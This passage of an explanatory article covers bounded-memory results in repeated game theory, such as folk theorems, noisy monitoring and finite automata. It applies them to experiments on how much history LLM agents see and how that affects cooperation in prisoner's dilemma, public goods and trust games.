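
Their remedy is to vary the length of the signals. In a group of three, a signal of two, three or four repeated rounds means the group is punishing player 1, 2 or 3, respectively. Five repetitions mean normal play, and six to eight mark phases that follow a punishment. A player who deviates during the signal for their own punishment gets a longer punishment. The window has to span a punishment signal, the longest punishment and the signal after it, which comes to 34 rounds for three players even if the basic punishment lasts only two rounds. An agent that can keep notes could write "punishing player 2, three rounds left" instead.

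#### The exact conditions

The theorem in the 2011 working paper covers every two-player game in which both players can earn more than their secure level at once. For larger groups, it requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently. For any desired accuracy, there is one window length and one minimum level of patience that let players come that close to any payoffs in the folk theorem's range. The journal version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016), extends the result to players who can choose their moves at random. The players need no messages, shared random signal or clock.

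Earlier results relied on stronger assumptions. As Barlo and colleagues describe it, a 1998 paper by Sabourian characterizes the outcomes for players who do not discount the future, assuming that the moves in any two phases differ for at least three players, which is impossible in a two-player game. In *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, Mailath and Olszewski let players condition their moves on the date (the round number) as well as on recent rounds, unless the set of actions is rich enough to make this unnecessary. Barlo and colleagues object that players must then keep track of a number that grows without bound. A language agent needs only a few tokens for this if the program prints the round number.

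The results also depend on what the window contains. Barlo and colleagues cite work by Liu and Skrzypacz on a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived partners. If players can respond to others' past moves but not their own, the only possible equilibrium outcomes under bounded memory are those that would also be equilibria of a single round. This is another reason for experimenters to state whether a window includes the agent's own moves.

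### When the record itself is noisy

The discussion so far has assumed that players know exactly what everyone did, but often they see only a result that depends partly on luck. For example, two agents who share a task may learn only whether the finished work passed a test, and a failure does not show whether one of them did less than its share. Game theorists call this imperfect public monitoring if everyone sees the same result.

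A short window can preserve a permanent punishment, but not if the players' strategies depend only on noisy results. A few lucky results may then look like cooperation, and the players start cooperating again. A longer window makes this less likely.

But in some cases no finite window is long enough to match unlimited memory. Cole and Kocherlakota's *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring* (2001, published in a journal in 2005) studies strategies that depend on the last K results and compares the possible payoffs with those of unlimited memory. For some parameter settings the two sets of payoffs are identical once K is large enough, but for others they differ however large K becomes. Barlo and colleagues summarize the extreme case, a prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection is the only equilibrium with finite memory, however patient the players are, although unlimited memory allows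 others.

This result applies only to equilibria in which both players make the same move after every sequence of results, so they cannot punish one player without punishing the other. In *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?*, Hörner and Olszewski (2009) call the finding an artefact of a further restriction that Cole and Kocherlakota placed on strategies. They allow players to make different moves and require results informative enough to show statistically who deviated. Under these conditions, finite memory again suffices for a folk theorem. Horner adds in the abstract of a talk on this work, *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, that with two players the payoffs must exceed those of some equilibrium of the single round.

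Barlo and colleagues point out that this theorem needs a rich set of possible results, and that the length of memory it requires depends on the players' patience. It may not apply when the record is only "passed" or "failed". If two agents see only such a verdict, their developer might improve cooperation more by recording who did what than by adding older verdicts to the window.

### Losing count of the rounds

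A finite window can also make cooperation possible in a game with a known last round, where backward induction rules it out for players with full memory. More generally, Yang and Rinard (2023) show in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* that if each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of the single round, then players in any subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game play a single-round equilibrium every time. Neyman notes that in the prisoner's dilemma, even equilibria that are not subgame perfect result in constant defection.

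*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) proves that limits on complexity can allow cooperation even when players care only about their own payoffs and know the game completely. Each player chooses a finite automaton at random from those within a size limit. In the survey's statement of the result, k is any positive whole number and T is the number of rounds. If T is large enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. For k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the limits may be anywhere from 100 to 100 million states, if 10,000 rounds is long enough, which the statement leaves open.

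An automaton with 100 million states can easily count to 10,000, so cooperation does not depend on the players being unable to count the rounds. The equilibrium must instead give them other uses for their states, as the long arbitrary sequences in Hernández and Solan's construction do. Neyman also shows that once the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, at a high enough rate, the limit on states makes no difference and the players again defect in every round.

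Measured this way, language agents with notes are far beyond the limit in Neyman's theorem. An automaton with 2⁵⁰⁰ states can play any strategy in a 500-round prisoner's dilemma, since it can have a separate state for every possible sequence of the partner's moves. A 31-token note written with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has more than 2⁵⁰⁰ possible contents, so the theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation from an agent that keeps notes. A window of ten rounds has only about a million possible contents, or roughly 500²·², which is closer to the sizes in the theorem.

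Suppose two agents play exactly 500 rounds, see only the last two rounds, without round numbers, and follow the two-round rule. An agent that defects in any round up to 498 gains 2 and then loses 4. In round 499 the gain and loss cancel out, so an agent benefits from defecting only in round 500. But, as with permanent retaliation, an agent that has lost count cannot single out the last round. If it defects whenever it sees two rounds of mutual cooperation, it triggers another punishment every few rounds. Defecting at random does not help either, because a defection in nearly any round lowers its total payoff. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although both agents know that the game has a last round.

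An agent that reasons about its position reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose it knows that the game lasts 500 rounds and that its window shows ten. When the window is full, the agent must be somewhere between round 11 and round 500. If it considers all 490 possibilities equally likely, it puts the chance of another round at 489/490, or about 0.998, far above the threshold of 0.618.

An agent that sees only the most recent rounds may still be able to tell which round it is in from other information in its context. Numbered lines reveal the round, and so does a running score, because 1,497 points after steady cooperation at 3 points per round means that 499 rounds have passed. Time stamps and a display of tokens used allow an estimate, and a summary may mention how long the partners have been cooperating. Agents could in principle also keep count through their own moves, but in a game with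 only two possible moves, each mark would be a defection, which the partner would punish.

Most of the cooperation remains if only one of the two agents loses count of the rounds. If that agent follows the two-round rule, its partner does best by cooperating for 499 rounds and defecting in the last. The agent that lost count cannot protect itself by defecting first, because it does not know when the end is near.

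Neyman remarks that people do not always defect in repeated games with a known end, contrary to the theory. Language models learn from text that people wrote and may cooperate there because people do, so cooperation in round 490 of 500 is weak evidence that an agent has lost count. A better test would run the same game with and without showing the agent the round number and compare the last few rounds.

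### Equilibria that agents may not reach

These theorems establish that equilibria exist, but they do not predict whether two given language models will play one of them, or which one. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium, no matter how long the window is.

Even programs that learn by trial and error may settle on very different outcomes. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) studies players that see a fixed number of recent rounds and use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each move in each situation and updates it after every round. Consider an equilibrium in which any player who deviates does strictly worse. If the players' tables start close enough to those of the equilibrium and change in small enough steps, the players keep playing it with high probability. Such equilibria can support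 nearly any payoffs in the folk theorem's range, and constant defection is also one of them. The starting point therefore largely determines the outcome, and a language model's starting point depends on its training and prompt.

Two agents can also fail to cooperate because their strategies, though reasonable, don't match. Suppose both see the last three rounds and both punish a mismatch and then forgive, but A punishes for two rounds and B for three. After one accidental defection, both defect for two rounds. In the third round A cooperates and B defects, and this new mismatch restarts the punishment, so they never return to cooperation. A averages 0.67 points a round and B 2.33, whereas both would have earned 3 if they had kept cooperating. Longer windows and greater patience don't help, because the agents already have enough memory but haven't agreed on how long a punishment lasts.

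A developer who controls both agents can create agreement between them by putting the same rule in their instructions. The cooperation rate then measures how well the models follow that rule, not whether they would have found one themselves.

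## Experiments that vary how many past rounds agents see

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of seven open models in repeated games, varying the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. In most combinations of model and game, the agents cooperated less as the history got longer. Two players who can cooperate with a short history can also cooperate with a long one by ignoring the older rounds, but language models might not ignore them.

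### How the experiment worked

The models ranged from Mistral-7B (about 7 billion parameters) to GPT-OSS-120B (about 120 billion). In each game, two or three copies of one model played each other. Liu and colleagues used windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds and ran every combination three times. Each line of the record gave the round number, all players' moves and the resulting payoff. The prompt also included the current round number, the window length, a 99% chance of another round, and an instruction to maximize total payoff in the long run.

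Agents had no summaries or notes, and later prompts contained only moves and payoffs, not the reasoning agents wrote before each move. This kept the prompts short. When Liu and colleagues later trained a model on examples from one of the games, 99% of the examples fit within 3,072 tokens, about 0.3% of a million-token context window. The experiment therefore tests what agents do with a longer record, but it doesn't show what happens when the record no longer fits in the context window.

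The four games all tempt players to defect, but in different ways.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, as before.
- In the public goods game, three players each start the round with 1 point and either keep it or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally. A contributor gets back only half of their own point.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, then the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher one loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
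- In the Trust Game, two players move at the same time, and their payoffs depend on their role. One player earns 20 by defecting alone. The other earns only 6 that way, less than the 10 from mutual cooperation.

The table gives each player's payoff per round. Its last column is the lowest continuation probability at which the threat of permanent defection deters a player, calculated as in the first section.

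| Game | All cooperate | All defect | Best payoff from defecting alone | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Public goods | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Trust Game | 10 | 4 | 20 or 6, by role | 0.625 |

The agents believed that δ was 0.99, far above all of these values, so impatience cannot explain a failure to cooperate.

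Liu and colleagues write that each game continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to 500 rounds. Such games would last about 100 rounds on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach round 500. But every game seems to have run for all 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues report 378,000 pieces of written reasoning, which is exactly 7 models × 4 games × 9 windows × 3 runs × 500 rounds.

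The difference affects the averages, because late rounds count for more in a 500-round game than in one that ends at random. With 80 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 113.8 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, or 134.5 if each round is weighted by the chance of reaching it. Play was better early on, so games that ended at random would have shown a milder decline.

### What happened as the window grew

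Agents that saw no past rounds cooperated little in most games. In the Trust Game, none of the seven models cooperated more than 15% of the time, as theory predicts for players without memory. Seeing one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but longer windows often lowered it again.

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation decayed with longer windows in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10. In the best-known case of decay, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% with two rounds in view to 20.6% with 80. The table gives the cooperation rate, in percent, for this and six other combinations.

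| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
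| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 63.1 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |

Some combinations fit their group poorly. Mistral-7B in the Trust Game belongs to the group of 18, although it lost only three points between windows of 2 and 80 rounds. Of the 18 combinations, 15 lost more than 20 points over that range, and the three smaller declines were all Mistral's. The group of 10 does not meet its 95% standard if one includes windows of 0 and 1. Even without them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game drops to 90.2% at ten rounds before it recovers.

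Llama-4-Scout fits neither pattern neatly. In the Traveler's Dilemma, it almost never claimed 5 when it saw one past round and almost always did when it saw two or more. Its cooperation fell from 82.6% with two rounds to 45.8% with 80 in the public goods game, and from 45% to 2.2% in the Trust Game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every window from 1 to 80, but its cooperation collapsed in the Trust Game. So whether a longer history reduces cooperation depends on the game as much as on the model.

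Some of the largest changes happen when the window is only a few rounds long. Llama-3.3-70B went from 100% to 50.8% in the Trust Game when the window grew from one round to two. With one round in view, a pair of identical agents can easily lock into a single state. If the model always cooperates after mutual cooperation, one such round leads to cooperation in every later round, and the same goes for mutual defection. Such locking would produce scores of 0 and 100 with no variation between runs.

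Three runs per combination are too few for a reliable average when some runs end in cooperation and others in defection. In the Traveler's Dilemma at 40 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B's average cooperation rate was 34.2%, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points. Those figures are consistent with one run of near-total cooperation and two of near-total defection. At ten rounds, the agents cooperated throughout all three runs.

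In the Traveler's Dilemma, the cooperation rate also overstates some of the harm from longer windows, because a claim of 4 counts as a failure to cooperate. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% with a 2-round window to 8.0% with an 80-round window, but its payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points a round. Its agents had mostly settled near 4 points each, when both could have had 5. With the 80-round window, GPT-OSS-20B earned 2.17, close to the minimum for two players who undercut each other.

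High scores also need careful interpretation. When two agents cooperate in every round, as five of the seven models did in the prisoner's dilemma at most window lengths, a longer window only shows them more cooperation. Because these games don't show how the agents would respond to a betrayal, they are weak evidence that the models can handle a long memory.

### A strict rule would decline too

If two players defect whenever their window contains a mismatch, and 1% of moves go wrong, cooperation falls from 81% with a window of 10 rounds to 67% with 20 and 21% with 80. Cooperation can therefore decline with longer windows even when the agents aren't confused, because they punish every visible offence and a longer window keeps each one visible for longer.

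GPT-OSS-20B reaches nearly the same figure at 80 rounds, but it was already down to 23.4% at 10. One likely reason is that the models do not restart cooperation. Under the rule, a window full of mutual defection means the punishment is over and both players should cooperate again. A language model can take the same window as proof that its partner will never cooperate. Liu and colleagues give an example from round 256 of a Trust Game between two copies of Gemma-3-12B, both with the same 80 rounds in view. One copy reasoned that the other player consistently defected and that it should keep mirroring this behavior.

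With only two rounds in view, the same model would cooperate again after a defection to try to get its partner to do the same. A short window makes forgiveness easy because the defection soon drops out of view. A rule that uses only the last two of 80 visible rounds would give the same result, but the prompt did not tell the models to use only those rounds.

### Four tests of why it happens

Liu and colleagues ran four further analyses to find out why a longer record lowers cooperation. Agents may see more defections to punish, or they may misread a long record.

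#### Counting words in the reasoning

The weakest of the four analyses counts words from two lists. One list contains forward-looking terms such as "future", "long-term", "signal" and "forgive", and the other contains terms that Liu and colleagues associate with following the past and avoiding risk, such as "exploit", "retaliate", "pattern" and "consistently". At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50.4% of the matched words in the combinations that kept cooperating and 34.0% in the others.

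In a second count, Liu and colleagues compared how often five models used defensive and cooperative words. When the window grew from 2 rounds to 80, defensive words stayed about as frequent, but cooperative words became rarer in all five models. In GPT-OSS-20B they fell by 57%, from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand words. The researchers conclude that the agents lose sight of cooperation rather than become more suspicious.

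However, two agents stuck in mutual defection have little cooperation to write about, so the vocabulary may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The word lists also misclassify some reasoning. Llama-4-Scout's argument for continued cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma is that both players have "consistently" chosen the highest claim and that a partner who is undercut might "retaliate". Both words count as backward-looking, although the argument is about the future.

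#### Training on forward-looking reasoning

To test whether the style of reasoning matters, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on reasoning from six models playing the public goods game. They had Llama-3.3-70B score 12,000 examples and kept those that scored high for forward-looking content, coherence and reference to the history, regardless of the move that followed. After they removed near-duplicates, 1,843 examples remained.

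| Game, 80 rounds in view | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100% |

The training data came only from the public goods game, so some of what the model learned transferred to three games it had not trained on. Its scores on general tests of math, knowledge and coding barely changed. But the gain in the Traveler's Dilemma was unreliable. At windows of 5, 20 and 40 rounds, 12% to 25% of runs still ended with both players claiming the minimum.

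It is less clear what the model learned. Among the examples that passed the filter for forward-looking reasoning, 98% ended in cooperation, so training on them also rewards cooperative moves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces this problem but does not remove it. A control using cooperative examples with little forward-looking reasoning could have tested whether they work as well.

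A score of 100% also leaves open whether the trained model still retaliates. The model played only against copies of itself, and an agent that always cooperates would get the same score. That agent would get the worst payoff every round against a partner who always defects.

#### Replacing the record with an invented one

The third test separates the length of the record from its content. In the Trust Game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the latest with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column of the table comes from the main experiment and shows cooperation when agents saw only two rounds, both real.

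| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | 2 real only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

All five models cooperated more when they saw two real rounds and 78 invented cooperative ones than when they saw 80 real rounds, so a prompt of that length does not by itself prevent cooperation. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models respond to the defections in the record. They also cooperated more with the invented rounds than with the two real rounds alone. A long record of cooperation, even an invented one, made them more willing to cooperate, as it should for a reciprocal player.

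The effect disappeared for most models once half of the record was real. The real rounds came after the invented ones, so the models may have given more weight to recent events or simply followed the pattern nearest the end of the prompt. The design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The effect of length may also depend on content. A mixed record of 80 rounds is harder to interpret than 78 identical lines. A cleaner test of length would vary the number of rounds while keeping the share and position of defections the same.

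Liu and colleagues ran a variant in the Traveler's Dilemma that included some rounds of mutual defection among the invented rounds, in proportions based on real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 41.8% when all the invented rounds were cooperative to 3.1% with the mixed rounds. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. Gemma-3-12B's rate barely changed, from 99.0% to 94.5%, although it was only 35.3% with the real record. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout almost always cooperated under both conditions.

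#### Removing the written reasoning

In the fourth test, Liu and colleagues told the models to output only their move. Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in every round of the Trust Game at 80 rounds, compared with 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate in the Traveler's Dilemma rose from 8.0% to 85.2%.

These two differences are the largest, and Liu and colleagues highlight the game with the largest difference for each model. Their full tables give a fairer comparison. At 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4, and 100% either way in 7. One exception is Gemma-3-12B, which contributed to the public goods game 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

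The models that cooperate without reasoning often do so whatever the record contains. Five of the seven cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma even when they saw no past rounds, so they could not have been reciprocating. Without reasoning, models seem to give a habitual answer, which is cooperative for some models and games and uncooperative for others. Removing reasoning makes agents less sensitive to a long record partly because it makes them less sensitive to any record.

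The comparison between runs with and without reasoning has two further weaknesses. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so they may have kept reasoning when told to output only a move. Both still declined with longer windows in several games. The results for a window of three rounds also look wrong. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public goods game 79.2% of the time at that window and 0% at every other. Llama-4-Scout claimed the maximum 99.3% of the time at three rounds, but less than 1% at two and at five. Both odd values are close to the results with reasoning, so some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

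#### How far the result extends

No independent replication appears to exist yet. The seven models are also much weaker than the leading commercial models of 2026. Before its extra training, Mistral-7B solved only a third of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. The study gives mixed evidence about how stronger models would behave. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B each kept cooperating in three of the four games, but GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, did so in only one. In each of the other three, cooperation declined less steeply for Mistral-7B, the smallest model, than for GPT-OSS-120B.

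All the main games were between copies of one model with windows of equal length. Two copies with the same record tend to reason alike, which may make both mutual cooperation and mutual defection more likely. A separate test paired agents with two-round and 80-round windows, but both were still copies of one model.

### When a longer record brought cooperation back

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), an earlier experiment, found a different effect. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. To choose how many past rounds to show the models, the experiment used an opponent that always defects. The best reply is to defect as soon as that pattern is clear, so a good history window should lead to steady defection.

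Against a partner that never cooperated, Llama 2 began to defect consistently after about 5 to 10 rounds, whether it saw the full record or only the last ten rounds. It kept defecting to the end with the ten-round window, but with the full record it soon began to cooperate again and always cooperated after about round 50. Fontana and colleagues repeated the test with other window sizes and found that windows of around ten rounds gave the expected behavior. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each behaved the same at every window size, although GPT-3.5 was slow to settle on defection.

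Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 returned to cooperation because of a built-in preference for cooperative answers and difficulty drawing conclusions from long prompts. In their tests, the models answered most questions about the game, such as who did what in a given round, correctly 80% to 100% of the time. If Llama 2 could find the facts, its problem probably lay in acting on them. Llama 2 did much worse on questions about scores and counts when an early version of the prompt had no running totals. Adding the totals made its answers to those questions almost perfect.

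A longer record made Llama 2 too forgiving in this test, but it made most agents too unforgiving in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The opponents explain part of the difference. Llama 2 played a fixed opponent, so its errors could not change its partner's moves. In games between copies, each defection enters both records and provokes more. More cooperation also counted as a mistake in the 2024 test and a success in the 2026 one. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the opponent was.

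Fontana and colleagues used the ten-round window for the rest of their study and concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more cooperative than people. They chose that window because it made Llama 2 behave sensibly against a constant defector. Llama 2 might have cooperated at a different rate with less hostile partners if it had seen the full record.

### Judging a partner from ten rounds

An agent with a short window can also misjudge its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested one reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a ten-round window in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model's opponents followed one of five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, move at random, tit-for-tat, or permanent retaliation. The prompt did not name the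 game or the opponent's strategy, and it gave the chance of another round as 70%.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which strategy the opponent was using and one about which move the model would make. They read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to each option. This let them follow the model's beliefs as they formed, over 50 games per opponent.

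By the end of its reasoning, the model identified constant defection in 96% of rounds and constant cooperation in 88%, and it usually replied to both by defecting, which earns the most against either. It identified tit-for-tat in only 51% of rounds, and its average confidence in the right answer fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten. Its tendency to defect rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

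The window is part of the cause. Once ten rounds of mutual defection fill it, the record looks the same as it would against an opponent that always defects, because the earlier rounds in which the opponent answered cooperation with cooperation have dropped out. A longer window would have kept those rounds in view, so more history might have helped in this setting, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test this by varying the window.

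The model could have tested its belief by cooperating once, which earns 0 instead of 1 against a defecting partner. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, that move restores mutual cooperation, which adds 2 points in each later round, or about 4.7 points on average (2 × 0.7/0.3). The test therefore raises the model's expected score if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is more than about 21%.

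Reasoning often made matters worse. Against tit-for-tat, the probability that the model would make the better move fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong belief, the model had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one example, it correctly settled on tit-for-tat, then looked again at its own defection in round 3 and changed its mind. It expressed less doubt later in the games, whether or not it was right.

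Against the other four opponents, reasoning improved both the model's beliefs and its moves, so it is hard to call written reasoning harmful in general, even though Llama-3.3-70B cooperated perfectly without it. Reasoning helps when the visible rounds identify the opponent, and can hurt when they fit several opponents equally well. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested one moderate-sized model against opponents that never learn, so two adaptive agents could behave differently.

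### People with more and less memory

Liu and colleagues compare their result with *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which varied the working-memory capacity of human participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation was highest when memory was limited. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline at greater capacity to grudges and to the noise in a long history.

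The resemblance is suggestive, but working memory and a history window are different constraints. A person with little working memory has to remember past rounds while thinking about the next move. A language model with a two-round window has the text of both rounds in its prompt, which doesn't strain its capacity.

Experiments that do strain capacity give less consistent results. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), participants who classified tones throughout the game cooperated less and punished their partners less than those without the extra task. An earlier study, *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016), reports no effect of load on the foundations of social cooperation. Both studies concern mental effort, so neither shows what people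 do when they see fewer past rounds.

People also seem to adjust to their situation in ways that small models do not. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models with data from an earlier experiment on people. Over 100 rounds, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partner kept changing. Three of the models cooperated more than 87% of the time under both conditions. These models answered with a single letter and, when the partner was fixed, saw the full record of play. The long record did not make them defect, but they may have made little use of it.

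Human memory is also selective. In the 2016 study, participants met partners with trustworthy and untrustworthy faces, some of whom cheated. They were better at remembering who had cheated when the cheating contradicted a trustworthy appearance. A history window drops rounds by age alone, even when a round contains a surprising betrayal.

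## Summaries and resets: what has to be carried over

A history window drops one old round each time a new one arrives, so every move stays visible for at least one later choice. A reset removes the older record all at once. Programs usually replace that record with a summary, and resets that leave no summary show what a summary has to do.

### When nothing survives a reset

Suppose a program erases both agents' records after every ten rounds, and both agents know when. They begin round 11 with an empty record, so no later move can depend on what they did in round 10. Each therefore earns more by defecting in round 10, as in a single prisoner's dilemma. By backward induction, as in a game with a known last round, they also defect in round 9 and every round before it. Both agents therefore defect in every block, and making the blocks longer or the agents more patient does not change this.

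A sliding window of ten rounds doesn't have this problem, because the two-round punishment described earlier sustains cooperation once δ reaches 0.618. Even a one-round window is enough for permanent retaliation if it shows both players' moves. An agent in the last round of a 1,000-round block can see 999 earlier rounds but still has no reason to cooperate. A program that keeps the latest round word for word and erases the rest also restores cooperation, since both agents can then see the last move before the reset.

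The backward reasoning also requires agents to know where they are in the block. Suppose each agent's prompt contains only whether anyone has defected since the last reset, with no round numbers or list of moves. While both cooperate, all ten rounds of a block look the same. An agent that considers them equally likely expects 4.5 more rounds before the next reset. If any defection makes both agents defect until the reset, defecting gains 2 points immediately and then loses 2 in each remaining round, or 9 on average (ignoring the small chance that the game ends first). Cooperating does at least as well as defecting in any block of three or more rounds.

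Real resets are hard to predict, because the program triggers them by token count and messages vary in length. If a reset follows each round with probability r and gives no warning, a punishment that lasts until the next reset continues from one round to the next with probability δ(1 − r). The condition for cooperation becomes

δ(1 − r) ≥ 0.5.

With δ = 0.998 and a reset every hundred rounds on average, the left side is about 0.988, so unannounced resets that clear both records together do little harm. An agent that can see its token count, or is warned that its context is nearly full, is more like the agents with known blocks.

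### What one surviving bit can do

Now suppose both agents carry the same single bit across each reset, recording whether anyone defected without provocation in the block that just ended. If the bit is 0, they cooperate until somebody defects, and then both defect for the rest of the block. If it is 1, they defect for the whole block. A defection counts as provoked if it responds to an earlier defection in the same block, or if the block began with the bit at 1.

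The last round of a block of m rounds is the most tempting time to defect, since no punishment can follow before the reset. The offender gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in each of the m rounds of the next block. Cooperation therefore pays as long as

δ + δ² + … + δᵐ ≥ 1.

A player who defects earlier in a block loses more, because the punishment starts immediately and still runs through the next block. A player who cooperates during a punishment earns 0 instead of 1 and doesn't affect later play, so neither player has a reason to deviate from it. For blocks of ten rounds, the condition holds at any δ above about 0.5002. Carrying one bit between blocks therefore makes steady cooperation an equilibrium where the players would otherwise defect constantly.

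The result depends on what the bit records. Suppose it records whether anyone defected in the last block. The table compares the two versions.

| Bit at the start | Moves in the block | New bit: unprovoked defection | New bit: any defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both cooperate throughout | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | A defects in round 7, then both defect | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Both defect throughout | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the agents are carrying out a punishment. If the bit records only unprovoked defections, it returns to 0 and they cooperate again, but if it records any defection, it stays at 1, so each punishment triggers another and they defect forever.

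The second version still deters deliberate defections, as permanent retaliation does, but it can't recover from accidental ones. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and only about 11% of moves in a 500-round game are cooperative. With the bit for unprovoked defections and ten-round blocks, the long-run cooperation rate is about 77%. Limiting the carried-over punishment to the first two rounds of the new block raises it to about 88%.

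Whoever updates the bit needs its previous value. Ten rounds of mutual defection may be a punishment, or they may have begun with both agents attacking in round 1. The moves are the same in both cases, but the bit should be 0 after the punishment and 1 after the attack. A model that summarizes only the latest block therefore cannot determine the correct value.

### What a summary has to keep

The bit is enough for one simple rule. Other forms of reciprocity need more facts, and the bit's weaknesses show which ones.

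Once either agent has defected in a block, the bit will be 1, so a second offence in that block adds no punishment. Both agents therefore have to defect until the reset. If the agents carried over a count of offences instead, each offence could lengthen the punishment in the next block, and the agents could go back to cooperating sooner. Rules such as "defect for good from the third offence on" and the running tally of cumulative reciprocity also need counts.

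The bit does not record who the offender was either, because both players defect during the punishment and the victim suffers as much as the offender. If the offender instead makes amends by cooperating for one round while the victim defects, the pair loses 1 point in total, compared with 4 for each round of mutual defection. This deters a first offence when δ is at least two thirds, since the offender gains 2 and then loses 3 a round later. But the agents must know who defected first, because if each considers itself the victim, both defect.

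| Fact to carry over | What depends on it | Space in a 500-round game |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an offence still awaits an answer | Whether to punish after the reset | 1 bit |
| Who defected first | Who should make amends | 1 bit |
| Whether the latest defection was an answer | Whether to retaliate against it | 1 bit |
| Each player's number of defections | Tallies and limits on repeated offences | 18 bits |
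| The round number | When a punishment or agreement ends | 9 bits |
| Promises and agreements, with their conditions | Whether a move breaks one | A sentence each |

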